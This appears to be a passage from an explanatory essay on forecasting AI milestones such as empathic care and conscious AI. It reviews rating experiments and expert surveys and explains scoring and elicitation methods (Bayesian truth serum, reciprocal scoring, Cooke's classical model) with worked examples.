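It is also unclear whether the lead would hold in speech. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared the voices of people interviewed by a human or by AI. The 24 who spoke to a human sounded more positive, energetic and assertive than those who spoke to AI, who sounded much like people answering a fixed list of questions. These were market-research interviews and nobody rated empathy, so this is only a hint that people may respond differently to a human voice.

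### When people know who wrote the reply

Patients will normally know whether they are dealing with a doctor or a machine. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of the forum questions from 2023 to measure how much this matters. Each of 1,454 American adults imagined being the patient and rated one reply. The researchers varied both who had written the reply and who they said had written it.

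| Average empathy rating (1 to 5) | Told that a doctor wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctors' replies | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labelling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its rating by about 0.3 points, whoever had written it. Replies that ChatGPT had written scored about one point higher than doctors' replies, so they still rated higher when both were labelled truthfully. The doctors may have scored lower partly because they were short of time, since assistants who didn't know who had written each reply found the doctors' replies much more hurried.

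The size of the label effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed checks, including anyone who misremembered the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had been told a doctor wrote the reply and 476 that a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal in size, the chatbot groups lost far more people, and those who remained in them may have been unusual.

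Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that labels reduced AI's lead without removing it. ChatGPT was 0.83 points ahead of the crisis-line volunteers when raters didn't know who had written each response and 0.38 ahead when they did.

The effect of labelling a reply as human or AI may depend on the kind of empathy the reply expresses. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People rated a reply lower even when they only suspected that a human had used AI to help write it.

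Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked about each kind of empathy separately in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. In two experiments, 641 and then 500 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. They thought AI's advice showed more understanding of the friend's feelings and more motivation to help than human-written advice, whatever the label said. They did not rate AI's advice higher on whether its author seemed to share the friend's feelings. In the second experiment, an AI label lowered that rating from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5, but had no clear effect on the ratings for understanding or motivation. Readers apparently find it easier to accept that AI can understand them than that it can share their feelings.

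People who receive a reply about their own troubles may judge it differently from onlookers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with such recipients, who felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were labeled truthfully.

People also tend to choose a human over AI when they can. In three studies, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or AI. Participants chose a human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet rated AI's replies as better. AI's lead was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 when crisis-line volunteers or people selected for writing well had written them, so whether AI does "as well as a human" depends on which humans it is compared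 with.

### How a judge's preferences can affect the verdict

Wishful bias usually affects only the forecast, because anyone can check the outcome, such as whether a machine has won an Olympiad medal. When the capability is empathy, someone has to judge the outcome, and their preferences can affect the verdict too.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI's advantage over human partners in short conversations came mainly from people who had wanted to talk to AI. Those who had wanted a human but got AI mostly rated it no higher than people rated humans. A language model scored AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to have been in the people rather than in the replies. AI could therefore reach a milestone in a trial that recruited only volunteers eager to try it, but miss the same milestone in a trial of ordinary patients.

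A criterion that compares AI with doctors is safer than one that requires a fixed score. In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings for every kind of empathy, but this didn't change which author was rated higher. If the ministry had set a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5, ChatGPT's replies in Ruben and colleagues' experiment would have passed with a doctor's name on them and failed with a chatbot's.

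A wishful forecast can look accurate when the forecaster and the judges share a preference. Suppose a panel of doctors will vote in 2030 on whether AI provides empathic care. A doctor who dislikes the idea gives a "yes" vote a 10% chance, and a developer who loves it gives 80%. If the panel shares the doctor's dislike and votes no, her Brier score is 0.01 and the developer's is 0.64. A panel of enthusiasts might watch the same consultations and vote yes, which would give the doctor 0.81 and the developer 0.04. An analyst with only the first verdict would find no sign of bias in the doctor's forecast, because the same dislike influenced both the forecast and the outcome.

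Hiding the author's identity removes prejudice against machines, but it also removes information that some people think is essential to empathy. Someone who believes that empathy must come from a being that cares would reject a blind test, just as an art dealer would refuse to accept a perfect forgery as a Rembrandt. Organisers could report blind and labelled results separately, and say in advance which one decides the question.

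### Whether empathy requires feeling or cost

The psychologist Anat Perry argues that AI cannot provide what people value in empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) sets out her two reasons before disputing them. The first is that people want someone to share their pain or joy, and knowing that AI wrote the words destroys any sense of this. The second is that human empathy is tiring and limited, so a person who offers it to you shows that you matter to them, whereas AI would comfort anyone who asked, without effort.

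A thought experiment makes this position hard to dismiss. A widow gets a kind letter every week from an old friend, then learns that he paid a company to write them and never read her replies. The letters did comfort her, and their words haven't changed, but she has lost something real because she believed he cared and he didn't. A patient may likewise want to know that her suffering matters to somebody. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) reports the argument that care depends on patients sensing real feeling in the person treating them, and that naming and understanding their emotions is not enough. Thornton compares AI's benefits to those of a placebo, which can make people feel better, though that isn't sufficient reason to prescribe it.

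The opposing view, which Wenger and colleagues describe, is that empathy should be judged by whether the recipient feels cared for, comforted and understood. Its best example may be a doctor who feels nothing for her thirtieth patient at the end of a long shift, yet still listens, understands him and says what he needs to hear. Most people would say that he had received empathic care, and nobody checks what she felt. Medicine values empathy largely because it can reduce pain and anxiety. If a machine has the same effect when no doctor is free, it seems perverse to tell the patient that he hasn't really been helped.

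Tagesson and Stenseke add that recipients' attitudes can't settle what counts as empathy. A parent's care for a child is no less valuable because the child doubts it. Attitudes also change. In one experiment, people who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. Against the argument from cost, Tagesson and Stenseke cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine because the person hugging them believed empathy was unlimited.

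This rebuttal works better against the argument from cost than against the argument from feeling. The people giving the hugs presumably felt something, whereas AI may be unable to share feelings, as Tagesson and Stenseke accept. The remaining disagreement is whether empathy depends partly on the giver. Experiments with ratings can't resolve this because they show that people care who wrote a reply, but not whether they are right to care.

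### Three questions that both sides could accept

*In praise of empathic AI* describes how Inzlicht and three colleagues worked together to decide where AI might help and where it might do harm, although members of the group had disagreed about what empathy is. A forecasting question can also help people who disagree about empathy agree on narrower matters, because it names an observable result without judging its value. Each question below has a deadline of 31 December 2026.

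*Will a publicly available AI system average a higher score than the original human samples on five published, written tests of understanding and managing emotions?* The answer is yes, because the models that Schlegel and colleagues tested had done so by January 2025. A doctor who believes that only people can empathise could accept this answer, since the question is about test scores and not about feeling.

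*Will a published, randomised experiment with at least 500 raters have found that AI's written replies to patients' questions get higher average empathy ratings than doctors' replies to the same questions, when raters know who really wrote them?* Yes, Ruben and colleagues met this criterion in December 2025. The 749 people who had truthful labels gave ChatGPT an average of 3.30 and doctors 2.58. Truthful labels make the question fairer to people who think the author matters, because raters who object to sympathy from a machine can give it a lower rating.

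*By December 2026, will a randomised trial of at least 300 patients have found that patients rate an AI, on average, no more than one point lower on the 50-point CARE scale than other patients rate practising doctors?* Patients rating the AI must have discussed their own health with it aloud, knowing it was an AI, and every patient must have had three consultations. None of the experiments described here meets these criteria, because they relied on written replies, on raters who weren't the patients, or on a single short exchange. A judge with only this evidence would record the milestone as not met. To keep enthusiasts from deciding the result, the trial would have to enrol patients before they knew whether they would get the AI or a doctor, and count the ratings of those who had hoped for the other.

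## Forecasts of conscious AI and scoring without an agreed answer

Researchers usually define consciousness as subjective experience, which means that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to be in pain. A forecast of conscious AI is therefore about whether a machine feels anything, which a trial can't settle by showing that patients felt understood by it. People with different theories of consciousness accept no common test for it, so nobody can write resolution criteria that would satisfy them all.

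Asking an AI system whether it is conscious would not settle the question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists, who expected some AI systems to claim experiences they lack and others to deny experiences they have. People also disagree about how much a system's own answer should count. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 48% of American adults and 34% of AI researchers said that the AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it had subjective experience.

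Good performance would not settle whether an AI is conscious either. In the same survey, 68% of the public and 43% of the researchers thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist as well as a skilled human does. If an AI seemed to do so, people who held this view could conclude that it was conscious or that it wasn't really a good therapist, while others would learn little about whether it was conscious.

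Both groups still gave a median probability of 60% that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience. The researchers' median for such an AI existing by 2100 was 70%. A forecaster who held both views should give only a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that by 2100 there will be a conscious AI that people can recognise as one. One objection from Caviola and Saad's survey is that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a computer can be conscious, in which case no forecast could be right.

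### When people expect conscious AI

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, with these medians:

| AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist (asked of everyone) | 10% | 25% |

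Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The researchers' mean probability for 2024 was 12%, compared with a median of 1%, because a minority thought it quite possible that conscious AI already existed.

Other respondents named the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and the median answer was 2050 in both groups. They could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median dates between the two groups. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, however, the German public had rated AI consciousness much more likely than the experts did. Dreksler and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two question formats, which had produced dates 17 years apart when AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task.

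The researchers were much more favourable than the public to building AI with subjective experience. Only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build it, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. 41% of researchers and 27% of the public agreed that developers should actively try to build it. Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a government ban, compared with 41% of the public.

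The researchers and the public gave similar dates for conscious AI, whereas the researchers should have given earlier ones if wishes strongly affected dates. The public gave a higher probability that it would never exist, which resembles the pattern among the football experts, where those who answered "never" tended to want a development less. But researchers and the public also differ in knowledge, so comparing researchers with one another would be a better test. About 260 of them rated the statement that developers should never build conscious AI, and an analyst could check whether those who agreed gave later dates.

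Caviola and Saad's specialists included AI researchers and policy experts, philosophers, scientists, seven professional forecasters and people who study digital minds. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, and the survey counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. In early 2025 the specialists gave a median probability of 20% that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They put the probability that people would ever create one at 73%.

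It is hard to infer a specialist's wishes from a forecast. In their written reasons, the barrier specialists mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would stop anyone from creating digital minds, so a specialist who gives a low probability for 2100 may be worried about human extinction rather than reluctant to believe in conscious machines. The group also did not simply predict what it wanted. Opinions on a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 were mixed but leaned slightly in favour, yet the group gave a 40% chance that one would exist by then.

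The American public's forecasts were far earlier in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which a nonprofit has run since 2021. In 2023, the median guess was that sentient AI was five years away. Most Americans apparently don't want it, as *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing it in late 2024. As with the German public, disliking the prospect did not lead people to deny it.

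The 22-year gap between the AIMS survey (2028) and Dreksler and colleagues' survey (2050) probably comes partly from wording. The AIMS survey asked people to guess how many years away sentient AI was, without mentioning a probability. The samples also differed, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to both kinds of sample, 17% of the national sample and 11% of Prolific users believed that sentient AI already existed. Fewer Prolific users supported a ban (57%). These differences seem too small to explain the gap.

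### Guessing what colleagues believe

Caviola and Saad asked each specialist to guess the median probability that others in the same field would give for digital minds by 2040. Specialists could earn more for accurate guesses, which can be checked immediately even though no one can yet check a forecast of conscious AI.

| Field | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
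| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7 people) | 30% | 15% |

The AI research and policy experts underestimated their colleagues' median by 18 percentage points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from saying they expect digital minds soon. Suppose AI policy experts each privately think there is a 50% chance of digital minds by 2040, but colleagues make fun of anyone who says so. Most of them say 30% in public or avoid the subject. Each then hears mainly low numbers and guesses that the others' median is about 30%, while an anonymous survey finds that it is 50%. If this happened, a ministry that relied on experts' public statements would expect digital minds later than the experts do.

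Self-selection could produce the same numbers. Suppose the median in the whole field is 32%, and the experts know this. If those who expect digital minds soon are more willing to answer a survey about them, the median among respondents could be 50%. The experts would then have judged their field correctly and been wrong only about who would take part. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who think the subject is important. Participants might also have believed that they had insights their colleagues lacked.

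Dreksler and colleagues' survey gives some support to self-selection, because its invitations to AI researchers said only that it was about AI. Both groups tended to think that their peers expected conscious AI earlier than those peers did, although respondents who gave dates guessed their own group's dates accurately. If AI researchers were widely hiding early dates, their colleagues should have made the opposite mistake. But only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, and policy experts may face more pressure than the average researcher. An organiser could tell the explanations apart by inviting a random sample of policy experts to a survey with a neutral title, paying them enough that most answer, and repeating both questions. If the 18-point gap shrank, self-selection would be the likelier cause.

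The seven forecasters overestimated their colleagues' median, which was 15%. Seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but their answers suggest that people who say nothing about conscious AI may privately doubt it, just as others may privately believe in it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Scoring with the Brier or logarithmic rule requires an outcome. Some researchers have instead proposed ways to score people using only their answers and their predictions of other people's answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced a method that gives a high score to answers that are more common than the group predicted:

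Score for an answer = ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted for it)

The average is a geometric mean, so a very low prediction lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The full method also rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose 100 AI researchers answer yes or no to whether a conscious AI will exist by 2040, and each predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts 45%. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts 25%.

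| Answer | Share who gave it | Predicted by those who said yes | Predicted by those who said no | Geometric mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 45% | 25% | 31.6% | +0.23 |
| No | 60% | 55% | 75% | 66.3% | −0.10 |

To see why this rewards honesty, consider a researcher who believes the answer is yes. She expects 45% to agree with her, but expects those who disagree to predict a lower figure. She therefore expects the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, which should give "yes" a positive score. A researcher who believes the answer is no can reason the same way about "no". His score turns out to be negative, but an honest answer was still his best choice given what he knew.

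This reasoning depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, which they generally do. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study that asked students whether they would wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those who said yes predicted that 61% of other students would wear it, and those who said no predicted 30%.

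The method has reduced exaggeration in experiments. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013), 133 people said which names and terms they recognised from a list of 72, including 24 that the researchers had made up. Some participants learned that the third of their group with the highest truth-serum scores would win $25. They claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people who had only a random chance of winning, even when the researchers also paid them 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

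Rewarding experts for honesty could help if social pressure makes them report later dates than they believe. It would not correct wishful bias, because a wishful forecaster sincerely believes her forecast. If a researcher believes conscious AI will exist by 2040 because she hopes it will, she is answering honestly when she says so.

A wish can also make people answer dishonestly despite the reward. Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, says the method assumes that respondents care only about maximising their score. A researcher who wants governments to ban conscious AI might privately doubt that it will exist by 2040 but answer "yes" to alarm them. Influencing a law may matter more to the researcher than a chance at $25.

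### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison to choose an answer for the whole group. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example above, 40% of the researchers said yes, while the ordinary average of the panel's predictions was 33% (0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 25%). The rule therefore selects "yes", although most of the panel said no.

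The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. According to PsyPost, almost everyone therefore expected others to say yes, and "no" was more popular than predicted. McCoy and Prelec compare the vote an answer received with the vote it would have received if it were true. A 60% vote for an answer may be evidence against it if 80% would have voted for it had it been right.

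MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The researchers could count errors because they knew the answers. Prelec told Princeton Engineering that the rule works when the crowd has enough information to determine the right answer. Someone in a crowd usually knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but a crowd may not have enough information to judge whether an AI is conscious, because perhaps nobody knows what makes a system conscious.

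The rule may also fail to distinguish enthusiasts from people with special knowledge. The 40 researchers who said yes might have seen evidence that the others had missed, or they might just love the idea of meeting a conscious machine. In both cases, they would say yes while knowing that many colleagues disagreed, so the rule would select "yes".

A wish shared by the whole panel is equally hard to detect. Suppose that without hopes, 20% of a panel would say "yes" and the panellists would predict, on average, that 25% would, so the rule would select "no". If everyone hopes for conscious AI, 60% might say "yes", and the panellists, knowing how hopeful their colleagues are, might predict 55%. The rule would then select "yes", and nothing in the answers or predictions would reveal that hope had changed the result.

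Caviola and Saad's results show how much the rule depends on who answers. The rule was designed for votes rather than probabilities, but the same logic would raise the AI research and policy experts' forecast above 50%, because their median was higher than they had guessed it would be. It would lower the forecasters' number below 15%. If self-selection explains why the experts guessed too low, raising their forecast would exaggerate the views of people who were unusually keen to take the survey.

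Experienced forecasters can misjudge other people's opinions too. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, compared Metaculus forecasts with the 2021 results of its AIMS survey. Forecasters underestimated public support for banning sentient AI and for giving it legal rights, and overestimated how many people believed sentient AI was possible. An answer can therefore be surprisingly popular because people misjudge each other's opinions, even if nobody has special knowledge.

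### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing accurate forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast:

Penalty = (own forecast − other team's median forecast)²

If a forecaster gives conscious AI by 2040 a 30% chance and the other team's median is 20%, her penalty is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The idea is that if everyone expects the other team to work hard and forecast accurately, the best way to match its median is to look for the right answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for subjects that are hard to score in the ordinary way, such as long-range scenarios.

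Karger and colleagues tested a version of it in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast outcomes that would be known later that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for being close to the actual outcome and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both did better than a group with no reward for accuracy. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, the people rewarded on actual outcomes did slightly better. This was a favourable test, because the superforecasters were more accurate than any other group.

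Agreement between teams does not guarantee accuracy. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. They ranked the policies' effects similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

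Forecasters can also agree without researching the question. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, and none of them could gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same. This works only if careful research leads everyone to the same answer, which seems unlikely for consciousness, where specialists disagree about basic theory.

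Reciprocal scoring can reward wishful bias when both teams share it. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of conscious AI by 2040, but both teams hope for it and each team's median forecast is 50%. A forecaster who reports 20% gets a penalty of (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09, while one who reports 50% gets none. A forecaster who knows that the other team is hopeful will therefore score best by copying its bias. The method discourages wishful forecasts only when the other team does not share the wish. If the other team's median were 20%, a forecaster who reported 50% would get the 0.09 penalty.

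Karger and colleagues recognise that people may adjust their forecasts to match biased colleagues, and recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records. But no one has a track record on machine consciousness, and the digital minds survey found large differences between fields. Even in the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a later questionnaire said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their actual beliefs, though only slightly.

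Mixing hopeful and fearful people within each team would make it less likely that both medians reflected the same wish, but the organiser would first have to ask the panellists what they wanted. Putting the hopeful people on one team and the fearful people on the other would not solve the problem. If the hopeful team believed 50% and the fearful team 10%, each would score best by predicting the other's belief, so the hopeful team might report 10% and the fearful team 50%.

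## Methods for correcting a panel's dates

A panel organiser can try to limit wishful bias before the experts answer, while they answer, or after their forecasts are in. Weighting the experts or recalibrating their answers afterwards usually requires a record of past errors. The earlier steps don't, so an organiser can use them even for a question about conscious AI.

### Before the panel answers

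The organiser starts by writing precise resolution criteria. According to *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), asking experts for forecasts is "of no value if the targets are not of high quality". A vague milestone also lets each expert forecast the version that suits her. The health ministry could test its draft by describing a dozen imaginary trial results to a doctor who dislikes empathic AI and a developer who wants it, and asking each which results would count as reaching the milestone. It should then clarify the draft wherever the two disagree.

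The next step is to balance the panel by what its members want. Suppose 80 of the 100 doctors willing to take part dislike the idea of empathic AI and 20 welcome it. Suppose also that the evidence supports a 40% chance of it by 2040, but doctors who dislike the idea forecast 10 points too low and those who welcome it forecast 10 points too high. All 100 would average 34% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%), while a panel with 20 from each side would average 40%. The organiser could also get 40% by keeping all 100 and giving each of the 20 hopeful doctors four times the weight.

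The two biases cancel out only if they are equally strong. If dislike lowered forecasts by 20 points and hope raised them by 5, the balanced panel would average 32.5%, which is better than the 25% from all 100 doctors but still too low. Balancing can also remove some of the panel's best evidence if many of the 80 dislike the idea because they have watched chatbots fail their patients.

A panel's forecasts can depend heavily on who is on it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018, one of which was devoted to human-level AI. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. After adjustment for job, region and gender, people at the human-level AI conference expected to wait about half as long for the 90% and 99% milestones as people at the other two. They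 may have wanted human-level AI more, or may have chosen that conference because they already expected it soon.

Choosing only the most knowledgeable experts doesn't remove wishful bias. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies from the 1990s. In those studies, the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge.

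To balance a panel, the organiser has to ask members what they want, and it is safer to do this separately from the forecasts. A doctor who has just said she would hate an empathic machine may give a late date to be consistent, or an early one to seem fair. The ministry could send the two questionnaires a few weeks apart and match them by code number, so that nobody has to sign either. It could also randomly choose which questionnaire each doctor gets first. If doctors who rate desirability first give different dates from the others, that question is changing the forecasts.

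### While the panel is answering

Asking for the probability by a fixed year seems slightly better than asking for the year that matches a fixed probability. Zellner and colleagues describe an experiment by Abbas and others that compared the two formats for uncertain quantities in general. Asking for the probability of a fixed quantity did slightly better overall on measures that included accuracy, and participants preferred it. This agrees with the card experiments, in which wishes affected people's predictions more than their probability estimates. Neither result comes from forecasts of AI milestones, where the choice of format has moved dates by 17 years.

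Decomposition means asking experts about parts of a problem they can judge well, then working out the forecast from their answers. It has a good record in energy technology, where experts have been poor at predicting costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and others, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each project had to customise them, then used past data to turn these ratings into a rate at which costs would fall. When they checked the method against the real costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual ranges by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily, so this doesn't show that the projections were precise.

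An expert is less likely to have strong feelings about how many parts a turbine has than about the future of wind power. For empathic AI, the ministry could ask engineers how soon software will respond to a tone of voice without an awkward pause, and trial managers how long it takes to recruit 300 patients, rather than asking either group whether a machine can comfort anyone.

Decomposition can also amplify wishful bias when experts judge a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose there are four steps and the evidence supports an 80% chance for each, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If wishful bias raises each estimate by five percentage points, the result is 0.85⁴, or 52%. An organiser should therefore also ask each expert for the overall probability directly and discuss any large difference from the calculated figure.

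Technical experts may know little about what happens to a technology outside the laboratory. Savage and colleagues (2021) proposed improving technology forecasts by repeatedly combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand policy and how new technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is probably an improvement, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but it doesn't show that the briefings made central estimates more accurate or less wishful.

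An easier way to make experts consider other possibilities is to ask them why they might be wrong. After the doctor gives her forecast, the organiser could ask her to imagine that it is 2030 and AI already provides empathic care, and to write down how that happened. She would then do the same for a 2060 in which AI still doesn't, and revise her forecast if she wants to. Zellner and colleagues report that short training courses have improved forecasting accuracy. The courses taught people to look for evidence against their beliefs and to imagine alternative outcomes, but they also taught probability, so it is hard to know which part helped. Imagining both outcomes seems well suited to correcting wishful bias because it makes the doctor look for evidence that her wish would have led her to skip.

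Experts' wishes can also affect which past cases they use for comparison. A developer may compare empathic AI to the smartphone, which spread quickly, while a doctor may compare it to electronic health records, which caused years of trouble. In Green and Armstrong's method of structured analogies, experts list similar cases and rate how closely each one matches before anyone draws a forecast from them. Zellner and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy from 32% to 46% in predicting decisions in eight conflicts. Those conflicts were between people, though, and the method might help less with predicting the timing of a technology.

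If answers are anonymous, a doctor who privately disagrees with her profession can say so without being identified. The Delphi method combines anonymity with feedback and repeated rounds, and some organisers also ask people with extreme forecasts to justify them anonymously. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, cites evidence that Delphi groups are more accurate than unstructured ones. Because Delphi combines several features, this evidence doesn't show how much anonymity contributes.

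Paying experts for accurate forecasts has mixed results. Zellner and colleagues describe a review that found payment helped when more effort led to better answers, but hurt performance on complicated problems, perhaps because people abandoned rules of thumb that had been working. Holding people accountable for their forecasts can also strengthen some biases. The ministry can't pay anyone for the accuracy of a 2040 forecast until 2040, so it would have to add questions about milestones that will be settled within a year or two and hope that careful habits carry over to the longer forecasts. It could pay experts sooner by using methods that score them without needing an outcome, but these methods can reward wishful thinking that the whole panel shares.

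How the ministry should pay experts depends on what it wants to learn. An analyst who wants to measure wishful bias needs to know what each expert really believes, so it is better to pay each one according to their own Brier score. A prize for the single best forecaster gives experts a reason to exaggerate whatever they alone know. Lichtendahl and others have shown that this can make the combined forecast more accurate, because the individual forecasts become less alike.

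### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine a panel's forecasts is to give every expert equal weight. Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, instead gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. The analyst first asks the experts seed questions, which the analyst can answer but the experts can't look up. For the panel on empathic care, these might be questions about finished but unpublished trials, such as what percentage of patients found a chatbot's advice helpful.

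Experts usually answer each seed question with three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the bins will contain, on average, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values, which is 1, 9, 9 and 1 for 20 seed questions.

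Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the model turns these counts into weights. The analyst first measures how far the counts are from the expected ones:

T = 2 × the sum over the four bins of [count × ln(count / expected count)]

An empty bin adds nothing to T. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 suggests the expert is badly calibrated.

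The model also gives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets an information score of 0.23 for that question, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

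Suppose three experts have answered 20 seed questions and have also given a probability for empathic AI by 2040. This example has no cut-off.

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight | Empathic AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.974 | 0.25 | 88% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist | 0, 5, 12, 3 | 0.055 | 0.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Developer | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 2% | 80% |

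For the psychiatrist, T = 2 × [5 ln(5/9) + 12 ln(12/9) + 3 ln(3/1)] = 7.62, and a calibrated expert would get a value that large only 5.5% of the time. The developer gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside them, when only about two should have done so. Her information score is four times the family doctor's, but her calibration score is about 160 times lower, so she has almost no influence. The weighted probability of empathic AI by 2040 is 34%, compared with 57% if all three counted equally.

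Cooke's model reduces a wishful expert's influence if her wishes worsened her answers to the seed questions, but it doesn't correct her forecast. It also can't identify wishful bias, because an expert who gives values that are too high for outcomes she wants and too low for outcomes she doesn't want will have misses in both outer bins, just like the overconfident developer. To find wishful bias, an analyst should include seed questions with welcome and unwelcome answers and count the bins separately for each kind, since questions about neutral facts wouldn't reveal it.

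The evidence for the method is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored better than their students on calibration and information when answering technical questions, as one would hope. Cooke and Goossens also compared the model's weights with equal weights, and with relying on the best expert alone, in 45 studies. But they judged the results by calibration multiplied by information, which the model also uses to set the weights, and they used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. It would be fairer to set the weights with half of the seed questions and test them on the other half.

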